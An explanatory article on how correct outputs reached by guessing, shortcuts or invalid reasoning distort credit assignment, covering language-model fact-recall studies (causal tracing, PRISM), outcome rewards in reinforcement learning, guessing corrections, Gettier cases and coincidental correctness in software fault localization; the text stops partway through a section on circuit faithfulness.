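# How Lucky Correct Outputs Corrupt Credit Assignment in Interpretability and Reward Learning

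## When a correct output is lucky

An AI system's correct output is lucky when it did not come from the competence people take it to show. For example, a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, may correctly complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored the children's author's birthplace during training, or it may have stored nothing about her and answered as it would for anyone with a Swedish-sounding name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to criticize earlier studies of how models recall facts. Those studies looked only at prompts that a model completed correctly and assumed that it had recalled the fact each time.

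A user who wants to know where Lindgren was born has little reason to care which process produced the answer, but the difference matters to people who use correct answers as evidence about the model or as a signal for training it. A researcher looking for where a model stores birthplaces may instead find the part that responds to how a name looks. A training procedure that rewards "Sweden" will strengthen guessing from the name as readily as it would strengthen recall of the birthplace.

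### Credit for parts and credit for actions

Both mistakes are failures of credit assignment, the task of deciding which of a system's parts or actions are responsible for a result.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, assign credit for an output to parts of the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers and holds a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at each layer and each position in the text. In causal tracing, one of the methods that Saynova and colleagues examine, researchers corrupt these hidden states, restore them at one place at a time and measure how far each restoration brings back the probability of the original answer. They credit the places where restoration has a large effect. The method locates whatever helped to produce "Sweden". To conclude that the model stores facts there, researchers must also assume that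 it was recalling a fact, which a correct answer alone does not establish.

Reinforcement learning assigns credit to actions. The model generates complete responses, called rollouts, and each receives a reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the better-rewarded responses more probable. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, describes how little this reward reveals about any single step. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem on one mathematics competition, and the only feedback comes at the end. GRPO, a common training method, computes one advantage for each rollout, which is how much better its reward is than the average for the same question, and applies that number to every token. GRPO therefore reinforces an invalid step in a rollout that ends in the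 right answer as much as the valid steps around it.

The two uses overlap in the training algorithm, because an update has to change particular parts of the network. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) distinguishes temporal credit assignment, which locates the step at which something went wrong, from structural credit assignment, which follows paths inside the model. Its standard example of the latter is backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error.

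More successes do not necessarily help. Zhang gives a small construction in which every recorded attempt succeeds and it is still impossible to say whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the action is either 0 or 1 and always matches a hidden coin toss. Two quite different worlds fit the record:

- Action 1 would have succeeded whatever the coin showed, while action 0 would have failed half the time. Action 1 is better by half a point on average.
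- Action 0 would have succeeded whatever the coin showed, while action 1 would have failed half the time. Action 1 is worse by half a point.

No method that uses only the text, the action and the reward can tell these cases apart. Doing so requires restoring the same situation, including the hidden coin, then trying the other action and comparing the results. The construction depends on something missing from the record, so it applies most directly to agents that work with outside tools and websites.

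### Guesses, shortcuts and faulty reasoning

The simplest source of luck is a random guess. Most language models do not abstain by default, so a model with no information about a person's birthplace will still name a city, and sometimes it will be right. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) isolates such guesses by giving each prompt two hidden completions that the model cannot tell apart, one that makes its answer correct and one that makes the same answer wrong. In 21 of 64 cases where the model needed more evidence than the prompt contained, it gave a firm answer without support. Eleven of those answers were right and ten were wrong. The near-even split largely follows from the design and does not estimate how often guesses succeed in ordinary use, but a score based on accuracy would have counted the eleven as knowledge. When a controller made the model fetch the missing evidence, the model corrected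 all ten wrong answers and kept all eleven right ones.

Models often guess without sounding unsure. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The degree of hedging was only a weak guide to whether an answer was right, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the questions left out what they referred to, so the model had to pick a referent. Models attempted 471 answers to these questions, and stated the assumption or noted that context was missing in only 27.

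A shortcut is a cue that often predicts the right answer without being what makes it right, like the Swedish-sounding name. Multiple-choice tests can contain many of them. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) points out that if a model beats chance when it sees only the answer options and never the question, the test may contain shortcuts, for instance from the habits of the people who wrote the options. A correct answer based on Lindgren's name is lucky because her actual birthplace played no part in it, and the model would have given the same answer for a namesake from Minnesota. It is lucky even though most people with Swedish names probably were born in Sweden, and a model that goes by names will be consistent, confident and right far more often than one that picks a country at random.

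Invalid reasoning can also produce a correct answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A response with a correct final answer but an invalid step is called a flawed positive, and researchers have measured how often models produce them by grading the steps as well as the answers. However, the written steps do not always record the process that produced the answer. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) treats correct actions with incorrect explanations as a form of luck because the mechanism behind the success is disconnected from the explanation. The same disconnection could also mean that a sound process found the answer and only the explanation is wrong.

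The answers discussed so far are all correct, but a grader can also accept a wrong one, as when a buggy program passes tests that never trigger the bug. Some papers use "false positive" both for this and for correct answers with faulty reasoning, which is unfortunate because the two problems need different fixes. A perfect checker of final answers would reject every buggy program and every wrong sum, but it would still accept 1/4 from the pupil who crossed out the sixes.

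### How many correct answers are lucky

Bayes' rule gives the proportion. Let p be the share of cases in which the model's knowledge or reasoning is sound. Let α be the probability of a correct answer in those cases, and β the probability of a correct answer in the rest. Out of all answers, a share pα is sound and correct, and a share (1 − p)β is unsound and correct anyway. Dividing the unsound part by the total gives

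lucky share of correct answers = (1 − p)β / (pα + (1 − p)β)

If a model has learned the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions, always gets those right and picks at random on the rest, then p = 0.4, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The model answers 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% of the questions correctly, and 0.15/0.55, or 27%, of those correct answers are lucky. This share can be quite different for other values of p, α and β.

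| Situation | p | α | β | Correct | Lucky share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, blind guessing | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 55% | 27% |
| Same, but a shortcut rules out two options | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 70% | 43% |
| Harder questions, blind guessing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 32.5% | 69% |
| Open answers, rarely guessable | 0.4 | 1 | 0.01 | 40.6% | 1.5% |
| Open answers, very hard questions | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 2% | 50% |

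Luck accounts for a larger share of a model's correct answers when the model rarely solves the question properly. Open-ended questions protect well against guessing until they become so hard that the model almost never solves them properly. If it solves them properly 1% of the time and stumbles on the answer another 1% of the time, half of its correct answers are lucky.

Accuracy alone does not determine the lucky share. The model in the first row scores 55%, but so does a model that knows 55% of the answers and never guesses right, and none of its correct answers are lucky. A model that knows 10% of the answers and has a shortcut with β = 0.5 also scores 55%, and 82% of its correct answers are lucky. Calculating the lucky share requires measuring β separately or checking which individual cases were sound.

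Writing the same rule in terms of odds makes it easier to see what a second test can add. Before any answer, the odds that a case is sound are p to 1 − p, here 2 to 3. A correct answer multiplies them by α/β, here 4, which gives 8 to 3. A second correct answer on the same point would raise them to 32 to 3, provided that an unsound model again had only a one-in-four chance of answering correctly. Repeating the same question does not meet that condition for a model with a shortcut, because the shortcut works equally well every time.

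### The correction for guessing

When multiple-choice tests came into wide use, critics complained that pupils could earn points by guessing. Test designers responded with a correction formula, which Frary (1988) explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*. The corrected score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers divided by k − 1, where k is the number of options per question. Someone who guesses blindly among four options gets about one right for every three wrong, so dividing the number of wrong answers by three estimates how many of the right answers were guesses. With 55 right and 45 wrong out of 100, the correction is 45/3 = 15 and the corrected score is 40, which is the number of questions the model in the example knew. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of microeconomic reasoning in language models, uses the same formula under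 the name normalized accuracy.

The formula assumes that an examinee either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all the options. Frary calls this view of guessing simplistic and the name "correction for guessing" a misnomer. Someone who cannot answer any of 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each will get about 5 right and 10 wrong, for a corrected score of 1⅔ instead of zero. A strong shortcut inflates the score more. In the second row of the table, the model still knows only 40 answers but gets 70 right and 30 wrong, for a corrected score of 60. False beliefs lower the score, because someone who is confidently mistaken does worse than chance and the formula deducts points they never gained by guessing.

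Even where the assumption holds, the formula is accurate only on average. If the model gets 20 of its 60 guesses right instead of 15, the formula returns about 47. Frary notes that when nobody leaves a question blank, corrected scores are a linear transformation of the raw ones, so the ranking stays the same.

The larger problem for credit assignment is that the formula corrects only the total. It estimates that 15 of the 55 correct answers were lucky but doesn't identify them. An interpretability researcher needs to know which prompts to exclude, and a training procedure has to assign credit to each rollout. If the model is allowed to abstain, penalties for wrong answers can reduce guessing, and *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* suggests scoring models that way. This should work better against blind guesses than against shortcuts, since a model that is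 confident in its shortcut would still answer.

### Knowledge that could easily have been error

Philosophers have studied the individual case. A long-standing definition treated knowledge as justified true belief, and *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gives two counterexamples. In the first, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a certain job and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job instead, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. In the second, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city he picked at random. Jones is actually driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's conclusions are both justified and true, but he doesn't know either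 of them. Both cases resemble a flawed positive, except that Smith relied on a false premise, while the pupil made an invalid step.

One influential response is the safety condition, under which a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* illustrates it with Bertrand Russell's stopped clock. Someone looks at the clock at noon, when it happens to read twelve, and forms a true belief about the time. Had they looked slightly earlier or later, the same method would have misled them. Defenders of safety disagree about how much error it allows. Timothy Williamson tolerates none in any close situation, while Duncan Pritchard permits a few errors in situations somewhat further off.

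To test whether a model's answer is safe, one changes details that could easily have been different, such as the wording, the order of the options or the person in question, and checks whether the answers stay correct. A model that infers birthplace from names will also say "Sweden" for people with Swedish names who were born elsewhere. The dispute between Williamson and Pritchard then becomes the practical question of whether one failure in twenty variants is enough to deny that the model knew.

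*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applies five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Several exclude lucky guesses, but for different reasons, so they require different tests. Under one, a guess is not a belief because it does not cohere with anything else the system holds, so the test is to ask about what follows from the answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but then that mammals do not lay eggs and platypuses do. Under strict coherence, it therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals, although it does under a definition that requires justification, since it could explain step by step why they count as mammals. The strict verdict seems too harsh, because many people who know what a platypus is would also say, if asked quickly, that mammals do not lay eggs. In the paper's survey of 105 people, the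 most popular definition required the belief to come from an intellectual virtue, roughly an aim at truth, and not from accident. Fierro and colleagues concede that how to test a model for this is an open question.

Asking about related facts reveals differences that repeating the same question misses. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that one model answered correctly in all 30 attempts and added misleading context to the prompt. Accuracy fell to 33.8%. That figure doesn't measure how much the model knew, because people who know a fact also give way when everyone around them denies it. A more informative comparison sorted consistently answered questions like these by how well a model did on neighbouring facts. For Qwen2.5, simulated peer pressure lowered accuracy by 16.0 points in the best 35% and 25.7 points in the worst. Xu and colleagues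 justify their measure with the odds calculation above, in which correct answers on neighbouring facts are further evidence because a model with one isolated memory would probably miss them.

Someone still has to decide which inputs count as nearby. *Global Safety*, a paper on the safety condition, describes a case in which Tom takes his temperature with the only working thermometer in a box of faulty ones. He could not easily have gone wrong if his method is "using this thermometer", but he very easily could have if it is "using a thermometer from this box". Counting only a narrow range of cases as nearby lets almost anything pass as knowledge, and counting a very broad range lets almost nothing pass.

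Arithmetic is a further problem for the condition. In another case from *Global Safety*, Paige works out 12 × 13 on a calculator that, unknown to her, displays random numbers. It shows 156. Her belief is trivially safe because 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible situation, but she got lucky. Limiting the condition to truths that could have been false does not solve the problem. If a colour-blind man says that a frog is green in a region where every frog is bound to be green, his belief is trivially safe too. Pritchard and Williamson therefore look at other beliefs that the same method could easily have produced, such as 12 × 13 = 146.

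When testing how a model multiplies 12 by 13, a useful variant of the question changes the answer. A model that has memorized 156 may pass every rewording, such as "the product of twelve and thirteen", because the answer stays the same. Asking for 12 × 14 or 17 × 13 tests the model's method.

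## How lucky test passes hide faults in software debugging

Software engineers encountered lucky correct outputs long before language models existed. A program with a bug can still produce the right output on a particular test. A debugging method that treats every correct output as evidence that the lines that ran are correct will then make the faulty line look sound. Researchers can measure this damage most easily in debugging, because the eventual fix shows which line was wrong.

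### Scoring lines by the tests that run them

In statistical fault localization, often called spectrum-based fault localization, an engineer runs a set of tests and records which lines each test executes and which tests fail. A formula then gives each line a suspiciousness score, which is high if failing tests execute the line and passing tests mostly do not. The engineer reads the lines from the highest score down until they find the fault.

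Bandyopadhyay (2013), in *Mitigating the Effect of Coincidental Correctness in Spectrum Based Fault Localization*, gives two common formulas, Ochiai and Tarantula. Let f be the number of failing tests that run a line and p the number of passing tests that run it, and let F and P be the total numbers of failing and passing tests. Then

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)

Both formulas give a score of 1 to a line that every failing test runs and no passing test runs. Each passing test that runs the line lowers its score.

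This works well if every test that runs the faulty line fails. Engineers call it coincidental correctness when a test runs the faulty line and passes anyway. Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, list three conditions for a bug to cause a failure: the test must reach the faulty code, the code must put the program into a wrong state, and that state must affect the output. A test that reaches the faulty code can therefore still pass if the code doesn't produce a wrong state, or if the wrong state doesn't affect the output.

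In the weak form, the faulty line runs but the program's state stays correct. Abou Assi and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the median of x, y and z, but has a line that picks y where it should pick x. Given 2, 1 and 3, the program returns 1 instead of 2 and fails. Given 3, 3 and 5, it runs the same faulty line but correctly returns 3, because x and y are equal. Similarly, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by a wrong method.

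In the strong form, the program's state goes wrong, but the error disappears before the output. *Kernel-based Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases to Improve Fault Localization Effectiveness* (Feyzi and Parsa, 2018) gives the example of a small calculator that computes a sum, a quotient and a maximum, then returns whichever one the user requested. The line that computes the maximum is faulty. A test that requests the sum runs that line and stores a wrong maximum, but passes because the program returns only the sum.

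### How a correct line outranks the faulty one

Suppose four tests fail and six pass. All four failing tests run the faulty line, and three of the passing tests also run it but pass by luck. The line's Ochiai score is 4/√(4 × 7) = 0.76. If an engineer knew which three passes were lucky, removing them would raise the score to 4/√(4 × 4) = 1. Relabelling them as failures would also raise it to 1, since the calculation becomes 7/√(7 × 7).

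A score of 0.76 does harm only if another line scores at least as high. Correct lines might, because a failing test also runs many of them before it fails, and some may have few passing tests to lower their scores. The table adds two such lines to the example.

| Line | Failing tests that run it | Lucky passes that run it | Other passes that run it | Ochiai score | After removal | After relabelling |
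|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty line | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct line A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Correct line B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Both correct lines initially rank above the faulty one. Removing the lucky passes puts the faulty line above A but only level with B, because it removes the one test that counted in B's favour. Bandyopadhyay makes the general point that even if an engineer identifies the lucky passes perfectly, removing them leaves the faulty line tied with any correct line that only failing tests and lucky passes ran. Relabelling the lucky passes avoids the tie here because it keeps the record of which lines they ran.

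In Feyzi and Parsa's calculator example, six tests fail and six pass, and three of the passes are lucky. All six failing tests happen to use positive numbers, so they all run the division line, which is correct. That line gets a suspiciousness score of 0.87, higher than the faulty line's 0.82. Relabelling the lucky passes as failures raises the faulty line's score to 1 and lowers the division line's to 0.82.

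### How common lucky passes are

Defects4J is a widely used collection of real bugs from Java programs, each with its fix and a set of tests. Abou Assi and colleagues used 395 of these bugs, from six libraries. For each bug, they added a statement that recorded whether a test reached the faulty code, and a handwritten check that compared the program's state with what the fixed code would have produced.

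Across all the buggy versions, 930 tests failed. Another 56,274 reached the fault and passed without the program's state ever going wrong, and 35,466 passed even though the state had gone wrong. About 99% of the tests that reached a fault therefore passed. One library, Closure, accounts for most of these tests, but the figure is still about 94% without it. If running the faulty code counts as unsound, β in the earlier formula for the lucky share is above 0.9.

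Lucky passes are only about 6% of all tests, because most tests never enter the method containing a given bug. Among the tests that do, roughly three-quarters are lucky passes. Selection probably explains some of this high share, since a bug that made most tests fail would rarely survive long enough to end up in a bug collection.

Some of the benchmark's tests also behave differently when run alone than when run with the whole suite, according to *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (2026), so a record of which lines a test executes may not match the result it is paired with.

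Errors disappear when later code discards information. For example, if a value should be 1 but is 4, taking the remainder after division by 3 gives 1 in both cases. Abou Assi and colleagues found that lucky passes followed longer paths from the fault to the output than failures did, with more remainder operations and conditional statements. Lucky passes were also more common in tests that exercised more of the program. In a smaller experiment on nine buggy versions of two other programs, the state was still wrong when the faulty function finished in all 464 lucky passes. Comparing it with the correct state at that point would have exposed every one of them.

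### How much harm they do

Estimates of the harm vary widely. Bandyopadhyay cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues on a program called space. With no lucky passes, Tarantula ranked the faulty line in the top 5% for 90% of faults. That figure fell to 25% of faults when the share of lucky passes reached 60%.

In *How detrimental is coincidental correctness to coverage-based fault detection and localization?*, Abou-Assi, Masri and Trad (2021) tested 52 scoring formulas on Defects4J and found much less damage. The harm was strong for 11 formulas and mild for 37, including the nine most popular or effective ones. Removing the lucky passes made the ranking worse for a considerable number of programs. One likely reason for the mild effect is that only the order of the lines matters, and a lucky pass that runs the faulty line usually runs the correct lines around it too, so their scores fall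 together. The 2021 result seems the better guide for ordinary debugging because it covers real bugs and many formulas, while the earlier figures come from one formula on one program.

The same study found that lucky passes do serious harm when engineers use coverage to decide which tests to keep. A common way to shrink a test suite is to drop tests as long as the remaining ones still cover the same lines. In the median example, the lucky test with inputs 3, 3 and 5 covers the faulty line just as the failing test does, so the procedure has an even chance of keeping the lucky test and dropping the only failing one. Without the lucky passes, the reduced suites detected the fault in every program studied.

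### Finding lucky passes without knowing the fault

Researchers could remove the lucky passes in these experiments because they already knew where the faults were. An engineer using suspiciousness scores to find a bug does not yet know which line is faulty, so they cannot tell which tests ran that line and passed by luck.

The usual workaround is to guess which passing tests were lucky by how closely their executions resemble those of failing tests. *FPA-Debug* (2016) clusters tests by their execution and treats a passing test as probably lucky if it lands in the same cluster as failing ones. Feyzi and Parsa instead train a classifier on the order in which each test executes the program's code, and relabel passing tests whose paths look like failures. In their measurements, 77.5% of the tests that clustering flagged were lucky, and clustering found 68.8% of all the lucky tests. The corresponding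 figures for their classifier were 87% and 89%.

Relabelling with the classifier reduced the number of lines an engineer would have to read under Ochiai by 17% if the engineer reads the faulty line first among lines with tied scores, and by about 15% if the engineer reads it last. For the compression program gzip, the average fell from 89 lines to 69 in the favourable case. The faulty line moved up the ranking in 77% of the buggy versions and down in 23%, though the drops were smaller than the gains.

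These improvements are useful, but identifying lucky passes by their resemblance to failures involves a guess about where the fault is. It assumes that the fault lies somewhere in the code that failing tests share. Relabelling then raises that code's scores, which reinforces the guess even when it is wrong. Suppose that in the worked example a detector misses all three lucky passes and flags the one genuine pass that runs correct line A. Relabelling that test gives A a perfect score of 5/√(5 × 5) = 1, while the faulty line drops to 4/√(5 × 7) = 0.68.

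Information from outside the test results can break this circularity. Bandyopadhyay asks the tester to inspect some lines and uses the answers to work out a minimum number of lucky passes. In the worked example, if the tester reads lines A and B and finds both correct, every remaining line scores below 0.89. If there is only one fault, all four failing tests ran it, so it can score that low only if at least two passing tests also ran it. The tester now knows there are at least two lucky passes, but not which tests they are.

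### When removal makes things worse

When a program has several faults, as many do, knowing exactly which passes were lucky does not guarantee a better fault ranking. In *Theoretical Analysis and Empirical Study on the Impact of Coincidental Correct Test*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied 7,528 program versions with several faults each. They used known labels to remove every lucky pass and no genuine ones, and the ranking got worse. In one comparison using Ochiai, the share of faults found in the top 1% of lines fell from 6.4% to 5.8%.

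A test that passes by luck despite running one fault can still help locate another. Suppose an engineer is looking for fault 1, and a lucky pass runs fault 2 but not fault 1. That pass lowers the suspicion scores of the many correct lines it runs, which helps fault 1 stand out. Removing it raises those scores and leaves fault 1's score unchanged. Wu and colleagues prove that removing such tests never improves fault 1's ranking, whereas removing passes that ran fault 1 and no other fault never worsens it. They recommend grouping the failing tests by the fault that caused them to fail, then removing, for each group, only the lucky passes that ran its fault. This improved the ranking in their simulation, but the simulation assumed the correct grouping was known.

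### From lines of code to neural networks

Much of this applies to research on neural networks. A method that compares successes with failures will go wrong if some of the successes are lucky, and a researcher who filters out the lucky ones by resemblance may build the expected answer into the data. The problem with several faults also has a close parallel. A model may recall some birthplaces and infer others from names, so a prompt that is misleading about recall can be good evidence about how the model uses names as a shortcut. The direction of the error differs, however, because a lucky pass in debugging makes a faulty line look sound, while a lucky answer in causal tracing can make the part of the model that responds to names look like a store of facts.

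Other features of debugging do not carry over to neural networks. A test either runs a line or skips it, so an engineer can count the tests that ran each line. In a standard neural network, almost every weight takes part in every answer, so researchers have to estimate how much each part mattered, with methods such as causal tracing. Failures are also easier to interpret in a program with a single fault, since every failing test must have run the faulty code. A model that has stored a fact, however, may still answer wrongly because of an awkward prompt.

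The largest difference between debugging and interpretability is that programmers eventually find out whether they located the fault correctly. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (2026) evaluates its method on 827 Defects4J bugs whose real locations are on record, and Abou Assi and colleagues used the same kind of record to count lucky passes. Such records also help in judging how far to trust a test suite as a training reward. Nobody has a comparable record of where a language model stores Astrid Lindgren's birthplace, and the information may be spread over many places. If an interpretability researcher discards the answers that look like guesses and gets a sharper picture of the model, the researcher has no known location to check that picture against.

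## Causal tracing and circuit discovery when correct predictions have mixed causes

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 and used it to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle layers. Because they studied only correct completions, their conclusion depends on how many of those the model got right by luck.

### How causal tracing works

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. To trace "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a researcher takes four steps:

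1. Run the model normally, recording every hidden state and the probability of "Sweden".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors that represent "Astrid Lindgren". The probability of "Sweden" usually falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one recorded state, such as the output of one layer's MLP at the last token of the name. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.
4. Do this for every layer and position, then average the results over many prompts.

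Suppose the probability of "Sweden" is 0.60 in the normal run, 0.10 with noise and 0.35 after one restoration. The restored state has an indirect effect of 0.25, which is half of the 0.50 that the noise removed. Dividing by the loss in this way gives the normalized effect:

normalized effect = (P_restored − P_noised) / |P_normal − P_noised|

Prompts differ in length, so researchers average effects by the role of each position, such as the last token of the subject or of the prompt. Meng and colleagues averaged over 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, their collection of factual statements. Restoring the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject had a decisive effect, and they inferred that these MLPs retrieve what the model has stored about the subject.

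### What an average can hide

If some of the answers are lucky, the average combines two patterns. With λ for the lucky share of correct answers, the average effect of restoring a place s is

average effect(s) = (1 − λ) × effect(s) in sound answers + λ × effect(s) in lucky answers

If guesses and shortcuts work differently inside the model, the term for lucky answers splits again, into one for guesses and one for shortcuts. A peak in the average effect shows that some answers depend heavily on that location in the model, but not how many.

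The table below uses invented numbers for a set of answers, one third of which come from recall. The noise lowers the probability of each recalled answer by 0.50 but lowers that of each other answer by only 0.05, because the model gave those answers a low probability to begin with.

| Restored state | Loss recovered, recalled answers | Loss recovered, other answers | Plain average effect | Normalized average effect |
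|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, middle layers | 40% | 5% | 0.068 | 17% |
| End of prompt, late layers | 5% | 30% | 0.018 | 22% |

The plain average ranks the subject as most important, although two thirds of the answers depend mainly on the end of the prompt. It weights each answer by how far its probability could fall, so confident answers dominate. Normalizing weights all answers equally and here ranks the end of the prompt above the subject, but the normalized average still doesn't describe either group of answers.

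### Separating recall from shortcuts and guesses

Saynova and colleagues examined each kind of prediction on its own. They built the datasets with a method called PRISM, which must be run separately for each model because one model may have stored a fact that another has to guess. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

PRISM sorts predictions by three criteria:

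- **Fact completion.** The prediction must be of the right type, such as a place when the prompt concerns a birthplace. A word like "the" does not count.
- **Confidence.** The prediction must appear among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt.
- **No shortcut.** Three filters look for cues that could have produced the answer. One gives the model a prompt of the form "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:" and flags the original answer if it appears in the top ten. Another replaces the subject with "he", "she" or "it" and flags the answer if the model still ranks it in the top ten. The last looks for overlap between the answer and the subject's name.

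The filters can miss shortcuts, so PRISM also uses the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, to estimate whether the model has memorized a fact. Examples of recall must have a subject with a popularity score above 1,000. For examples of shortcuts, Saynova and colleagues used invented people and organizations, because the model cannot have memorized anything about them.

These criteria define four scenarios. For each, the table shows how the researchers collected examples, one example from GPT-2 XL, and the main result of tracing 1,000 examples.

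| Scenario | Source of examples | Prompt and prediction | Most important MLP states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Popular subjects; correct, consistent answers with no detected shortcut | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore | Last token of subject, middle layers |
| Shortcut | Invented subjects; consistent answers with one detected shortcut | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": Ukraine | No place stood out |
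| Guesswork | Obscure subjects; answer appears under only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia | Last token of prompt, late layers |
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences cut before an ordinary word | "Benjamin later joined a number of": other | Last token of prompt, late layers |

Of the four scenarios, only recall produced the peak that Meng and colleagues reported. The two Llama models gave similar results. These results support the original claim about recall, because the peak was clear when the model probably knew the fact and absent when it was continuing an ordinary sentence.

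Saynova and colleagues then traced a mixture of 330 recall examples, 340 shortcuts and 330 guesses. The average effect again peaked at the subject in the middle layers, even though 67% of the examples did not involve recall. Someone who saw only this average would probably conclude that the model recalls facts throughout the set. Normalizing the effects weakened the peak, as one would expect if confident recall examples dominate the plain average.

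In this mixture the peak was in the right place for recall, but it would be wrong to assume that the other two thirds of the predictions work the same way. That error is different from mistaking a response to names for a store of birthplaces.

### How many of the original prompts were lucky?

Saynova and colleagues also checked the 1,209 CounterFact prompts. The filters flagged 510 as probably relying on a shortcut: 335 because of the prompt's wording, 155 because of a person's name and 20 because of both. Separately, 365 prompts had subjects so obscure that the model probably hadn't memorized the fact, and the filters had already flagged 172 of these. About 478 prompts, or 40%, had a popular subject and no detected shortcut.

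Some prompts reveal the answer. When a prompt ends with "professionally plays the sport of ice", for example, the model can add "hockey" without knowing anything about the person. For 22 of the prompts, corrupting the subject raised the probability of the answer.

The share of correct answers that were lucky may be lower or higher than 60%. It may be lower because the filters show only that a shortcut was available, and a model may know a fact that it could also have guessed. Lindgren's birthplace, for example, would probably fail the name filter even if the model had stored it. The share may be higher because some of the remaining 478 answers may also be guesses, which PRISM's confidence criterion could not identify because CounterFact has only one wording per fact.

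Saynova and colleagues do not present their mixture as proof that the earlier result came from a mixture. Their mixture and recall alone both produce the original peak, so the peak cannot show whether Meng and colleagues had a mixture or only recall.

### Blocking the flow of information

Attention knockout is a second way to compare the scenarios. A researcher blocks the attention connections that carry information from other positions to the last position, a few layers at a time, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues used this method on facts that models completed correctly and found that the answer depended on information from the subject in the middle and upper layers, and from the other words in the early layers.

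| Predictions | Fall after blocking the subject | Fall after blocking other words |
|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues' correct predictions | 60% | 45% |
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |

Saynova and colleagues point out that the original figures look like an average of recall and guesswork. Geva and colleagues measured 60%, which is the midpoint of 80% and 40%, although the match may be a coincidence. If the figures come from a mixture, the early contribution of the other words largely reflects guessing, and an account of recall should give it less weight.

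Shortcuts gave different results again. Blocking the subject made the answer more probable when the prompt's wording suggested it, but slightly less probable when a person's name did.

The traces differ enough for a small classifier to tell the scenarios apart. Saynova and colleagues trained one on the effects measured at three positions, and it identified the right scenario 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, where chance is 25%. On GPT-2 XL, 180 of the 225 test examples it labelled as recall were in that scenario, so using it to select recall examples from an equal mix of scenarios would give a set that is 80% recall. The classifier was trained on PRISM's labels, so it repeats any mistakes in them. Using it to choose examples for causal tracing would also be circular, because it selects examples by their tracing results.

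The labels contain mistakes. In 1,771 cases, GPT-2 XL gave a confident answer about an invented subject although the filters found no shortcut. For example, it associated the fictitious Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. PRISM leaves these cases out of its shortcut set, but similar undetected guesses could enter the recall set when the subject is real and popular. One recall example has the answer "Japan" for the music genre Shibuya-kei, and a model could easily guess that from the name. The recall set for GPT-2 XL is also narrow, since its 1,322 prompts were built from only 191 facts.

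Another limitation is that many of the shortcut and guesswork examples are not correct answers. For example, Serok Nuvrome does not exist, and Sonar Kollektiv comes from Berlin, not Russia. The comparison assumes that a guess works the same way inside the model whether or not it is right, which seems reasonable because the model has no access to the outcome. The last token also mattered more in the traces of low-probability predictions, which suggests that the four categories do not capture all the variation.

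### Circuits and faithfulness scores

Causal tracing measures one place in the model at a time, while circuit discovery looks for a set of connected parts that together perform a task. Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges carry the output of one node to another. A circuit is a small part of this graph that can still do the task after researchers replace everything outside it with uninformative values.

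*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual procedure for finding a circuit. Researchers write many examples of a task and pair each with an altered prompt. For every edge, they measure or estimate how much the model's output changes when the edge carries its value from the altered prompt. They average these scores over all the examples, then add edges to the circuit, highest-scoring first, until it reproduces enough of the model's behaviour.

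The faithfulness score measures how much it reproduces. Let m be how strongly the output favours the correct answer over the altered prompt's answer, averaged over test prompts. Then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

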